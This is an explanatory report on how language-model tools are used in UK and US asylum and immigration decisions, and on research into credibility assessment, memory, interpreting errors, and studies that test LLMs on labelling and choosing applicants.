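# Language models in asylum and immigration decisions: translation, summaries, country information and the reliability of human judgment

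## How asylum claims are decided and where language models are used

Asylum is the protection a state gives to a foreigner who would face persecution at home. To get it, an applicant must persuade an official, usually through an interpreter and often with little evidence beyond a personal account. The official decides largely by reading the interview transcript, reports on the applicant's country, and any letters or medical notes in the file. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that produces new text in answer to an instruction. In the United Kingdom, a language model now writes part of what officials read, and authorities in the United States use related tools.

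Officials still make the decisions. But one date or one word can change the outcome of a claim, and an official who has only a model's translation or summary may have no reason to doubt it. So it matters where in the process the model's text is used, what it can change there, and who could notice a mistake.

### Who counts as a refugee

Most states apply the definition of a refugee in the 1951 Refugee Convention, which a 1967 protocol extended. A refugee is a person outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and who cannot safely turn to that country for protection. This normally covers a gay man from a country that imprisons gay men, as a member of a particular social group, but generally not someone escaping a famine. People who do not meet the definition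 may still get another status if they face a real risk of serious harm, such as torture.

An asylum applicant has to prove a future danger, and the courts have set a standard of proof well below the "more likely than not" test of an ordinary civil case. In Sivakumaran (1988), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, required "a reasonable degree of likelihood" of persecution. In INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a fear can be well founded even when the chance of persecution is below 50 per cent, and gave ten per cent as an example.

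One reason is that the two possible mistakes differ so much in cost. Let $p$ be the probability of persecution on return, $C_R$ the harm of refusing someone who is in danger and $C_G$ the harm of protecting someone who is not. Granting is the better choice when $p \cdot C_R > (1-p) \cdot C_G$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{C_G}{C_G + C_R}.$$

If wrongly refusing asylum is nine times as bad as wrongly granting it, asylum should be granted once there is a ten per cent chance that the applicant needs protection. No court calculates like this, but the low standard of proof makes sense only if a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful grant.

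The other reason is that evidence is scarce, since people who flee seldom carry proof. Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025), an essay by three researchers, links this scarcity to the outsized weight given to the applicant's own testimony. The essay also points out that there is no "ground truth" for scoring a tool in this field, because human decision-makers disagree too much. This limits every evaluation of these tools, because an assessor can check whether a summary matches a transcript but can rarely check whether the decision was right.

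For UK claims made since 28 June 2022, the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 applies the low standard only to what would happen on return. The official must first find, on the balance of probabilities, that the applicant has the characteristic in question (or that the persecutors think so) and really does fear persecution. Much of the credibility finding, the official's conclusion on whether the account is true, must therefore meet the higher standard. A garbled date may harm an applicant's case more than it did before the Act.

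### The steps of a claim

In the UK, the Home Office, the interior ministry, handles a claim until it reaches a tribunal. According to *Regular procedure* (Lenegan, 2026), the applicant first has a short screening interview, then a substantive interview in which an official asks them to tell their story in full. The Home Office supplies the interpreter. Most substantive interviews take place over video. The applicant sits in Home Office premises, the interviewing officer may be at home or in another office, and the interpreter may join by audio only. Adults may bring a lawyer, but few do because public money almost never pays for one at this stage.

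The interview record is an English transcript of what the interpreter said the applicant said. It can run to 50 pages or more. The caseworker, the official who decides the claim at first instance, is not always the interviewer, and Lenegan expects the two to work in different regions more and more often. A caseworker who did not conduct the interview relies on the record in place of meeting the applicant. The applicant receives the audio recording afterwards and can, in principle, have someone check the English against it.

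The interview record can also be incomplete, and even an accurate summary cannot supply information that the interviewer never asked for. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, observed or reviewed 60 UK asylum interviews for an audit published in March 2026. Lenegan reports that the full basis of the claim was still unclear at the end of 19 of them, and that the Home Office decided many of these cases without a further interview.

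Next the caseworker compares the account with country information, which is evidence on conditions in the applicant's country. The main UK source is the Country Policy and Information Note (CPIN), a published Home Office document that combines this evidence with guidance for caseworkers. The caseworker then grants the claim or writes a refusal letter giving reasons. The quality of decisions was poor before model summaries came into general use. Only 52% of decisions met the Home Office's standards in its internal checks in 2024, and the National Audit Office reported "significant or fail errors" in 42% of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025.

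A refused applicant usually has 14 days to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which decides the facts afresh and can hear evidence that the caseworker never had. The tribunal disposed of 26,067 asylum appeals in 2025. About 31% were withdrawn, mostly because the Home Office had withdrawn its refusal. Judges determined 14,117 and allowed 39.5% of those. An allowed appeal does not prove that the caseworker made a mistake, since the judge may have had better evidence. The process is slow, and 80,333 asylum appeals were pending at the end of 2025. If the Home Office certifies a claim as clearly unfounded, the applicant cannot appeal and can only seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful and does not normally reconsider the facts.

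Other countries arrange the steps differently. In Canada, an independent tribunal, the Immigration and Refugee Board, hears most claims at first instance. In Germany, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees interviews applicants and decides their claims, and administrative courts hear challenges to those decisions. In some countries that lack a working asylum procedure, UNHCR decides who is a refugee.

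Some asylum applicants in the United States are no longer guaranteed an interview. Previously, an officer of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) had to interview people who applied from inside the country and were not in removal proceedings. As Immigration Equality (2026) describes the process in a lawsuit, the officer would then grant asylum or refer the person to an immigration court, where they could renew the claim. Since 28 July 2026, a USCIS rule, *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026), has let officers refer people without interviewing them. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS allows asylum officers to bypass some interviews* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimates that the change could affect about 444,000 pending cases and lead to more than 132,000 such referrals a year. The same source reports that immigration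 judges may then deny some of these claims without a hearing. For those applicants, the written form may be the whole case, and there would be no interview to reveal errors in its translation.

### Why a summary is new text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one (usually among the likeliest), adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, $\prod_t P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. To summarise an interview, the software gives the model an instruction and the transcript, and the model continues from there. The summary is usually good because training has made continuations that fit the transcript far more probable than ones that do not. But the procedure does not require the model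 to copy passages, and it has no step that compares the finished sentences with the transcript. Highlighted passages can mislead only through what they leave out, but a summary can also mislead by rewording, merging or adding information.

Suppose an applicant says that some men came to her brother's shop, she thinks in April, and the summary reads "Men attacked her shop in April." The summary is fluent and close to what she said, but it changes a visit into an attack, makes the shop hers instead of her brother's, and drops her doubt about the month. If she later mentions her brother's shop, a caseworker who remembers the summary may think she has contradicted herself. In this report, an omission is a fact in the source that the model's text leaves out, and a fabrication (often called a "hallucination") is a statement or source in the model's text that has no basis in the material.

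### Deciding, and preparing what the decider reads

Some immigration software makes some decisions itself. In 2018, Canada's immigration department began sorting visitor-visa applications with rules derived from machine learning, and for the simplest applications the system approves the eligibility part automatically. Language models in asylum work instead prepare the material that a person reads before deciding.

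Governments rely heavily on that difference. The Home Office has two such tools. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises interview records, and Asylum Policy Search (APS) finds and summarises country information in reply to typed questions. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) states that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". US policy draws a similar line. Federal agencies must apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" uses of AI, and a use counts as high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 high-impact uses in the DHS inventory of January 2026. DHS had excused another 46 that policy presumed to be high-impact, mostly on the ground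 that the tool only supported a decision.

Choosing what the decision-maker sees is already part of judging a claim. Delegated judgment is the part of a decision that the authorised person leaves to someone or something else, such as choosing which facts matter. A caseworker with a 50-page transcript has to pick out the few answers on which the claim depends. A summary on top of the file gives the caseworker a first selection before they start reading the transcript. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing critical of the Home Office, objects to the "human in the loop" defence on these grounds, arguing that signing off the decision does not remove the influence of the text that shaped the signer's view.

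Delegation of this kind is much older than language models. Interpreters choose the words, interviewing officers choose the questions, and the officials who write a CPIN choose the reports. But an interpreter can explain a choice afterwards, and a country note cites its sources. The pilot version of ACS gave no references to the transcript because its designers wanted to keep the tool technically simple.

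Alex Norris, then a Home Office minister, told Parliament in a written answer in April that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). This is a fair reply, because caseworkers who do so can overrule the summary's selection. Alsherif and Deen object that no rule requires caseworkers to check the output against the original. Both statements can be true, since a person can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary.

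In the pilot, caseworkers with ACS reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies a drop from roughly 72 minutes to 49. They logged these times themselves, and the evaluation did not establish whether they read faster or read less. Either way, the times suggest that the summary replaced some of the work of reading the transcript. How much judgment it also replaced depends on how people treat such text in practice, including their tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, known as automation bias.

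### Who uses what

The UK record is the clearest. APS was available to all asylum caseworkers from July 2025 and ACS followed in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group campaigns against both tools and obtained much of its material through freedom-of-information requests and MPs' questions. It identifies the model behind both as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) notes that no published government document names the model. A third tool, an assistant for writing asylum letters, was in development according to a 2025 ministerial answer (Norris, 2025, *Asylum*). It would bring generated text into the reasons for the decision. On 21 April 2026, the minister told Parliament that the Home Office does not use AI to transcribe asylum interviews (Norris,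 2026, *Asylum*).

American tools are more numerous and harder to classify. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has developed a real-time translation service with Microsoft Azure. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes a policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology who says that ICE uses it in immigration interviews. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's client alert *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* describes near-instant AI translation of foreign-language documents at USCIS. Neither account establishes that the translation is done by a language model.

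USCIS also uses tools that don't generate text but affect what officers look at. Alma's *What employers should know about USCIS's use of artificial intelligence*, a vendor's guide to the DHS inventory, describes two of them. One is a classifier that tags scanned evidence so that officers can find documents faster. The other is a model that looks for similar wording across applicants' written narratives as a possible sign of fraud. Browning (2025), in *The Automation of Deportation?*, warns that this comparison may disadvantage people with limited English. That seems plausible, since people who use the same translator or form-filler may well end up with the same phrases. An article in Just Security reports that USCIS has also used a language model to train refugee officers, and that DHS decided this use did not affect rights.

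This report does not cover dialect recognition, phone searches or facial age estimation, which are different technologies from language models, although Open Rights Group's *New report* lists phone searches and facial age estimation among the uses of AI in the UK immigration system.

| Authority | Step | Tool | Language model? | Status | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK Home Office | Reading the interview record | ACS, writes a summary | Yes | Live since 27 April 2026 | Norris |
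| UK Home Office | Country information | APS, finds and summarises notes | Yes | Live since July 2025 | Open Rights Group |
| UK Home Office | Decision letter | Writing assistant | Not stated | Planned (November 2025) | Norris |
| US, ICE | Immigration interviews | Real-time translation | Not stated | Live since June 2025 | FedScoop |
| US, USCIS | Documents in immigration applications | Document translation | Not stated | Live, according to a law firm | Cozen O'Connor |
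| US, USCIS | Evidence in immigration applications, including residence | Evidence classifier | No, it sorts documents | Live | Alma |
| US, USCIS | Asylum narratives | Text-similarity model | No, it compares wording | Live | Alma |
| US, USCIS | Training of refugee officers | Practice tool | Yes | Piloted | Just Security |

The table has no row for Canada, Germany, the other EU states or UNHCR, but this is only weak evidence that they use no language models, because public registers lag behind practice. ICE's translation service had been running for about a year before the DHS inventory listed it as deployed, and neither UK tool appears in the British government's register of algorithms.

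Some of the model-written text in a file comes from the applicant's side. Lawyers in the US immigration courts may draft filings with generative AI. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in EOIR Proceedings* (Owen, 2025), a memorandum from the courts' acting director, imposed no general ban on its use and no general duty to disclose it. The memorandum also told judges to watch for invented citations in filings and in their own decisions.

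## How decision-makers judge credibility

Most decisions to grant or refuse protection depend on whether the official believes the applicant's account, according to *Psychological research evidence in refugee status determination* (Herlihy, Evans Cameron and Turner, 2023). Applicants seldom have proof, and the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) guide for caseworkers, *Practical Guide on Evidence and Risk Assessment* (2024), explains why it is hard to find any later. Persecutors try to leave no evidence, and sending home for documents can endanger relatives. Officials generally can't ask the applicant's government either, because that could reveal that the person has applied for asylum.

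### The usual criteria

The EUAA tells caseworkers to break a claim into "material facts", the separate events or circumstances it depends on, such as a two-week detention after a protest. Caseworkers then test what the applicant says about each fact against five indicators.

| Indicator | What the caseworker looks for | EUAA's caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detail | The particulars that someone who was there would notice | The applicant must have known how much detail the interviewer wanted |
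| Internal consistency | Agreement between the applicant's statements, and with the documents they submit | Minor discrepancies are common, and the applicant must get a chance to explain important ones |
| Country information | Agreement with reports on the country | Reports can seldom show that something happened to a particular person |
| Other evidence | Agreement with relatives, witnesses and medical reports | Two relatives may have seen different parts of the same event |
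| Plausibility | Whether the events could have happened | Unlikely events do happen, so this indicator can never stand alone |

UNHCR's 2013 guidance has much the same list, as described in *Psychological assumptions underlying credibility assessments in Finnish asylum determinations* (2022). In December 2017, the UK's Upper Tribunal held that the Home Office's indicators are a helpful framework, subject to several caveats, according to a case summary in UNHCR's archive.

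EUAA forbids caseworkers to judge credibility by demeanour, such as tone of voice or eye contact, because its meaning differs between cultures and people. Practice varies. *An Empirical Analysis of Credibility Assessment in German Asylum Cases* (Baade and Gölz, 2023) examined 236 court decisions and found that judges relied on consistency, detail and how promptly the person claimed asylum, but also on conduct-based criteria that research has discredited. The Finnish researchers found no reasoning based on demeanour in 56 first-instance decisions, but add that it may have influenced officials who didn't write it down.

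Some doubt usually remains after a credibility assessment. UNHCR's handbook, which EUAA quotes, says that refugees can hardly prove every part of their case, so an applicant who has made a genuine effort should often get the benefit of the doubt. The European Court of Human Rights took the same view in J.K. and Others v Sweden (2016), but it also required applicants to give a satisfactory explanation when there are strong reasons to question their account.

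The EU directive under which EUAA wrote its guide turned this principle into a test. Officials could not reject an undocumented fact if the applicant met five conditions:

- They had made a genuine effort to support the claim.
- They had handed over everything they had and explained what was missing.
- Their statements were coherent and plausible, and did not conflict with available information.
- They had applied as early as possible, or had a good reason for the delay.
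- They had established their "general credibility", which covers their whole conduct in the procedure.

Two of these conditions depend on the applicant already seeming credible, so someone who appears to have contradicted herself can lose the benefit of the doubt when she needs it.

### Credibility and risk

In an asylum claim, the official decides whether to accept the facts the applicant presents, which is the credibility question, and whether the accepted facts justify protection, which is the risk question. An official may believe everything a woman says about being threatened by an armed group and still refuse her claim because the group no longer exists. An official may also disbelieve most of a man's story but still find him at risk, having accepted that he belongs to a minority whose members all face persecution.

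*LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions* (Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a short decision that contains both steps. Denmark's Refugee Appeals Board accepted that a 16-year-old Somali citizen had never been to Somalia, did not speak the language and had no family there. A sentence later, it turned from her past to her future and found that, as a girl alone, she would probably risk inhuman or degrading treatment if Denmark deported her there.

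EUAA's method carries only accepted facts forward to the risk assessment, and this gives small doubts a large effect. Suppose an official thinks it 45% likely that the police really arrested the applicant. If they did, the chance of persecution on return is 40%, and if they did not, it is 2%. Weighing both possibilities gives

$$0.45 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.02 \approx 0.19.$$

That is almost twice the 10% that the US Supreme Court once gave as an example of a well-founded fear. But an official who must decide on the balance of probabilities whether the arrest happened will find that it didn't, and will then assess the risk at 2%. If the official had been 51% sure of the arrest, the assessed risk would have been 40%. Nobody decides claims with numbers like these, but a method that treats each fact as either true or false can turn a slight loss of confidence, which may come from a single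 odd date, into a refusal.

### Memory and the criteria

The consistency indicator works only if truthful people describe the same event in much the same way each time. *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (Herlihy, Scragg and Turner, 2002) tested this with 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees in England. The UK had let all of them stay under group programmes, so they had not needed to tell a story to get status and had no obvious reason to invent one. Herlihy interviewed each person twice through an interpreter, three to 32 weeks apart. She asked 15 set questions about a traumatic event and similar ones about an ordinary event, and the participants rated each detail as central or peripheral to their experience.

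Every participant's two accounts differed. Discrepancies, including new information, averaged 32% of the number of details in the first interview (95% confidence interval 28% to 36%) and ranged from 1% to 65% across participants. One man first said that military police had "slapped around" his group and later that they had been "badly beaten". Discrepancies were more common in peripheral details. They also increased with the time between interviews among people with high levels of post-traumatic stress (a correlation of 0.70), but not among people with low levels.

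The finding on delay is the most worrying for asylum systems with long queues, but it is less certain than the main result. The researchers had not predicted it. The Bosnians also waited an average of 159 days, against 29 for the Kosovans, so the effect of delay is hard to separate from other differences between the groups. The gap between central and peripheral details was also fragile, and one of the two tests on the Kosovans alone did not confirm it.

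The study had no group of liars for comparison, but it still bears directly on how officials reason. A discrepancy $D$ is evidence of lying only if liars produce it more often than truthful people do, that is, if

$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{lying})}{P(D \mid \text{truthful})} > 1.$$

Let $D$ mean "the account contains at least one discrepancy". All 39 participants' accounts contained one, so for people like them the denominator is close to 1 and the ratio can barely exceed 1. On these results, a single discrepancy is almost no evidence about whether someone is honest. A large number of discrepancies, or a particular kind, might still be evidence, but this study cannot settle that.

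Ordinary memory is less reliable than many officials think. In *Refugee Status Determination and the Limits of Memory* (2010), Evans Cameron observed that researchers consider a person's recall highly consistent if she contradicts only a fifth of her earlier testimony, but that many members of Canada's refugee board would judge such a claimant a liar. Asylum interviewers ask about dates, durations, the order of events, names and exact words, all of which people remember poorly.

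Researchers disagree about how much trauma affects memory beyond ordinary forgetting. Herlihy and colleagues' 2023 article cites a series of studies against the assumption that people always remember traumatic events clearly. The Finnish paper finds no good support for the idea that traumatic memories are fragmented by nature, and reports that most researchers now think such memories distort in much the same way as neutral ones. In some experiments, people even remembered traumatic events better. Ordinary forgetting is enough to explain why an applicant gives the wrong month, so an official can disregard that error without settling how trauma affects memory.

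The amount of detail in an account is also an unreliable guide to its credibility. *Untested assumptions* describes research in which asylum seekers with post-traumatic stress and depression tended to recall their past in general terms, without specific episodes. People from more collectivist societies also often give accounts that are less detailed and less focused on themselves.

Herlihy, Evans Cameron and Turner report an experiment in which Van Veldhuizen and colleagues promised people a reward if they could persuade an interviewer that they had recently lived in the Dutch city of Tilburg. A third of them had, a third came from Maastricht and a third from Gothenburg in Sweden. Half of each group got 20 minutes to prepare online. The interviewer asked ten questions of the kind officials use to test where an applicant comes from. The real residents did somewhat better, but the answers did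 not identify all the truth-tellers and all the liars. Knowledge questions therefore give some evidence of where an applicant comes from, but probably not enough to justify a refusal on their own.

Emotion can mislead an interviewer in two ways. Signs of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress overlap with those people associate with lying, and in a simulated assessment by Rogers and colleagues they lowered credibility ratings. Distress also limits what applicants tell the interviewer. Bögner and colleagues questioned 27 people after their Home Office interviews and found that those who had felt most detached or unreal during the interview found it hardest to disclose personal information. Ten of the 27 said they had wanted to tell their story but the interviewer had prevented them.

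### From discrepancy to refusal

Officials nevertheless look for contradictions. *Untested assumptions* cites a 2005 study in which this was the most common rule of thumb among members of the Swedish Migration Board. The Home Office often gives perceived inconsistencies as grounds for refusal, according to *The texture of narrative dilemmas* (Abbas, von Werthern and colleagues, 2021).

The Finnish researchers identified 449 assumptions in the 56 decisions. They defined an assumption as a statement about the account together with the conclusion that the official drew from it. Nearly a third concerned consistency and almost a quarter concerned detail. Overall, 72.4% led to disbelief. That share would probably be lower in a representative sample, because Finnish officials don't have to explain why they grant asylum and 47 of the 56 cases were refusals. Consistency accounted for most of the assumptions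 that led to a favourable conclusion. The officials rarely considered another explanation for a gap or a contradiction.

Evans Cameron studied 162 Canadian decisions in which the decision-maker had found the claimant's response to danger implausible. The decision-maker discussed psychological evidence in only one of them, and dismissed it as irrelevant. In 22 of the decisions, the decision-maker used five sentences or fewer to conclude that the response damaged the claimant's credibility.

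Suppose a man says at his screening interview that soldiers held him for "a few days", and at his main interview that they held him for "about a week". The interviewer doesn't notice the difference and so doesn't ask about it. A caseworker later compares the two answers and writes that he has been inconsistent about the length of his detention. The answers do differ, but the caseworker then takes the inconsistency as a reason to doubt that the soldiers detained him at all, and the doubt about the detention as a reason to doubt him generally. The caseworker therefore doesn't give him the benefit of the doubt about a later death threat, for which he has only his word. Having rejected both the detention and the threat, the caseworker has little except his nationality on which to base the risk assessment.

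EUAA's rules should prevent this. The caseworker ought to have asked him about the difference, given little weight to a detail that wasn't central to the fact, and considered how people remember durations. But a caseworker can apply these rules only if they know what the man said and what the interviewer asked him. If he answered a closed question, a detail may be missing more because of the question than because of his memory. Only 12.2% of the 7,343 questions that Skrifvars and colleagues analysed in Finnish interview transcripts were open. An interpreter may also have turned "some days" into "a few days", or a summary may have dropped the word "about". A caseworker who reads only the resulting English would think the applicant had contradicted himself.

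### Language models that label credibility findings

Decisions like these are hard to study in large numbers because someone has to read them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested whether language models could do part of that reading. Their dataset, RAB-Cred, contains 273 published decisions of the Danish Refugee Appeals Board, which automatically reviews every asylum refusal by the Danish Immigration Service. The models had to identify whether the Board had assessed the applicant's credibility and, if so, whether the assessment was positive or negative. They labelled the Board's written assessments and did not judge applicants themselves.

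Two refugee-law experts first worked out written definitions on 73 cases and then labelled the other 200 independently. They agreed on 196 of the 200. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that two people would reach by chance, here about 37%:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.98 - 0.37}{1 - 0.37} \approx 0.97.$$

This is very high agreement for a concept that scholars and practitioners have trouble defining. It followed long joint work on the definitions and concerns what a text contains, so it does not show whether two officials would agree on whom to believe. In three of the four disputed cases, both experts had reported high confidence in their opposing labels.

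The researchers ran 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 30 combinations of instructions. They scored the models by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each of the three labels and averages the results. On the first 73 cases, excluding three used as examples in some prompts, Microsoft's phi-4 scored highest, at 90.5%. They then ran five models with three prompts each on the 200 test cases, where scores ranged from 84.4% to 94.7%. Guessing the label from the outcome of the appeal scored 53%.

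Prompt wording had a large effect. One model's score varied by more than 54% between prompts. Qwen3-30B's overall score was stable, but its answers on individual cases changed. On individual cases, changing the prompt often made more difference than changing the model. It clearly helped to explain in the prompt what counts as a credibility assessment. Asking a model to reason step by step helped mainly when the prompt lacked that explanation.

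All 15 combinations correctly labelled the same 144 of the 200 cases, and a majority vote among them labelled 192 correctly. More than half of the vote's eight mistakes confused a positive assessment with a negative one, a distinction the human experts found easier. Every combination found at least one credibility assessment where the experts saw none. One of the experts reviewed the eight mistakes and called four acceptable, two understandable and two unacceptable. In two of the acceptable cases, the expert reconsidered the original human label. But every combination made at least one unacceptable mistake, so a high average did not rule out a serious error in an individual case.

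The models had at most 35 billion parameters because the researchers wanted to run them on their own hardware. Much stronger models exist and could score higher. However, the decisions average only about 600 words and state the Board's reasons, which a model can recognise. A 50-page interview transcript contains no such reasons.

In the labelled cases, the Board's credibility assessments often matched its decisions. It had assessed credibility positively in 80.6% of the cases where it reversed a refusal, and negatively in 66.3% of those where it upheld one. In the remaining 83 of the 273 cases (30%), there was no credibility assessment or it did not match the outcome. The paper's text gives 41.5% for this share, which does not fit the counts in its chart. Even at 30%, the outcome is a poor stand-in for a credibility finding. The figures also can't show that disbelief caused the refusals,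 since the Board writes its reasons once it knows the result.

Other researchers already use AI for this kind of reading on a larger scale. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) used it to categorise tens of thousands of published Canadian refugee decisions to see how late claimants fare at each level of the system.

### Models that choose applicants or predict outcomes

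Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, gave 10,000 random pairs of immigrant profiles to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and told each model to act as a US immigration officer and pick the better candidate. The profiles listed nine attributes, including education, job, nationality and reason for applying. The study tested general admission decisions. "Escape persecution" was one of three possible reasons for applying, and no profile contained an account whose credibility could be judged.

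Mao and Zhao compared the models with people who had done the same task in an earlier experiment. Their estimates imply that the human participants would pick an Iraqi over an otherwise identical Indian about 35% of the time, compared with about 48% for GPT-3.5 and 59% for GPT-4. They conclude that nationality hardly affected the models' choices. That is fair for GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 had a modest preference in the opposite direction from the human participants'.

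The same models gave different results in conversation. When the researchers asked them to rank nationalities and explain the ranking, both favoured Germany and France. GPT-4 also suggested extra security checks for people from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia, although it preferred Iraqis in the forced choices. An audit that used only one of these methods would have missed the results of the other.

Entry history mattered far more than nationality. GPT-4 almost always rejected candidates who had once entered the United States without authorisation. GPT-3.5 and the human participants were much less harsh. GPT-4's response would be a serious fault in an asylum tool, since refugees often have no lawful way to travel. GPT-3.5's output also suggested that someone fleeing persecution who had often visited the United States might be insincere, because they could have sought asylum earlier. Finnish officials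 made similar assumptions about delay. Both models are now old, and newer ones may produce different results.

Prompt wording can change a model's decisions as well as its labels. In *Judge AI* (2026), an experiment outside asylum law, GPT played an appellate judge. It upheld the lower court more often when it ruled as a single judge than it predicted judges would when the prompt asked how many would uphold.

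Prediction is also difficult to rely on because past outcomes depend on who decided. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn’t Statistical*, applied three machine-learning methods to more than 59,000 Canadian refugee decisions. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that, in their results, the judge's identity and the date and place of the hearing predicted the outcome better than credibility assessments or the grounds of persecution did. A comparison of three judges who granted often with three who rarely or never did showed large gaps in grant rates, including 54% for LGBTQIA+ claimants. Those six judges came from the extremes, so the typical gap is smaller, and a gap can have a legitimate cause, such as a different mix of cases. But a model trained on such records can predict outcomes well by learning which judges refuse, without learning anything about which applicants are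 telling the truth.

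## Interpreting and machine translation

When a caseworker finds that an applicant has contradicted himself, the caseworker is usually comparing two English translations of what the applicant said or wrote. An interpreter produced one at the interview. The other may come from a different interpreter, a paid translator or a translation program. If there is any record of the applicant's original words, it is an audio recording or a written page in a language the caseworker doesn't understand, such as Dari or Tigrinya.

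### From the answer to the record

The interviewer asks a question in English and the interpreter translates it into the applicant's language. The applicant answers, the interpreter translates the answer into English, and the interviewer or a clerk types it. In some countries the interpreter then reads the typed record back to the applicant, who can ask for corrections.

An interpreter can distort an interview by changing the question. If the interviewer asks "What happened at the checkpoint?" and the interpreter asks the applicant whether soldiers stopped her there, she may simply say yes. The record then contains an open question and a one-word answer. A caseworker looking for detail will conclude that she had the chance to describe the event and couldn't, because nothing in the record shows that the interpreter changed the question.

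The answer can also change on its way back into English. These examples are invented:

| Change | Applicant's words | Interpreter's English | Possible effect on credibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | "I think it was in April" | "It was in April" | If she later says May, she seems to contradict herself |
| Addition | "They took my brother" | "The police took my brother" | If she later says it was a militia, she seems to change her story |
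| Change of meaning | "My mother's brother hid me" | "My brother hid me" | Her account no longer fits the family tree in her file |
| Change of style | "They beat me, they just beat me" | "I was subjected to repeated assaults" | She sounds rehearsed |

The last kind is the easiest to overlook because it leaves the facts intact. But officials treat the way someone tells their account as a sign of whether they lived through it, and in an interview record, the way it is told comes partly from the interpreter.

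Under EUAA's *Ten Essential Rules for Interpretation in the Asylum Procedure*, interpreters must not leave out, add or change anything, and must flag any obstacle to understanding. Interpreters are less strict in practice. In hearings at the Federal Asylum Office in Graz, Austria, they shortened and paraphrased statements and volunteered explanations. Some of this probably helped, since explaining a local custom can prevent a misunderstanding, but a reader of the record may not be able to tell the interpreter's explanation from the applicant's evidence.

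An applicant's answer can change again when it is written down. In Austrian review hearings, a clerk types the record under the adjudicator's supervision. In fourteen such hearings with English-speaking applicants from African countries, most interpreters adapted what they said to what the clerk needed to write down. In Belgium in 2011 and 2012, the asylum authority made no recordings of interviews, and officers had to write down all the applicant's statements "verbatim" during the conversation. In an earlier Belgian case, a man from Cameroon and his interviewer both struggled in languages that were not their own, and the official's report left out important details. The omissions could be shown afterwards only because a researcher had made her own recording.

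Reading the record back to the applicant catches slips, such as a number the typist got wrong, but it is much less likely to catch a consistent misunderstanding by the interpreter. If the interpreter wrongly believes that the applicant's word for "mother's brother" means "brother", the record will say "brother", and at the read-back the interpreter will translate "brother" into the applicant's original word. She hears what she said and agrees. People often test translation software at home by translating its output back and checking whether it matches the original, and this test has the same weakness.

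Having a lawyer at the interview gives the applicant another chance to clear up a misunderstanding. *Some Thoughts on Repair in Interpreter-mediated Asylum Interviews* describes interviews in which a public counsel can put clarifying questions to both the applicant and the official towards the end, while everyone who might explain an odd answer is still present. Few adult applicants in the UK have a lawyer at the interview, so misunderstandings there are more likely to reach the caseworker uncorrected.

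### What researchers have counted

The most useful figures come from Sweden, where Keselman, Cederborg and colleagues (2008), in *Mediated communication with minors in asylum-seeking hearings*, examined interviews with 26 Russian-speaking minors, each conducted by one of 10 caseworkers with one of 17 interpreters. They classified the caseworkers' questions by type, checked how accurately the interpreters rendered them, and compared the content of the original and translated messages. The interpreters were often inaccurate. Almost half of their misrepresentations altered the content, and one third changed the type of question, as in the checkpoint example. These are shares of the errors, so they do not show how likely any particular answer was to be mistranslated.

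The caseworkers relied heavily on focused questions, which are more likely to produce inaccurate information, and even their open questions tended to direct the minor to something specific.

Keselman, Cederborg and colleagues (2010), in *Asylum-seeking minors in interpreter-mediated interviews*, looked more closely at the minors' answers. They counted the types of question and response and assessed the accuracy of the interpreting. This study also had 26 Russian-speaking minors, with an average age of 16, and 18 interpreters. It probably draws largely on the same interviews, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent samples. Most of the answers were interpreted accurately, but an interpreter who gets 95% of 150 answers right still gets seven or eight wrong, and a refusal can depend on one of them. Keselman and colleagues concluded that mistranslations could substantially affect fact-finding.

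Keselman's doctoral thesis, *Restricting participation*, examines asylum interviews with unaccompanied Russian-speaking children who applied in Sweden between 2001 and 2005. In parts of these interviews, the interpreter and one other person talked in a single language, which left the third person out. In some of these exchanges the interpreter tried to exclude or discredit what the child said, often with the caseworker's tacit approval. The children also avoided questions that might reveal their age, their origin or where their parents or guardians were, and compensated by volunteering other information. A caseworker therefore can't be sure whether an evasive answer comes from the child or the interpreter.

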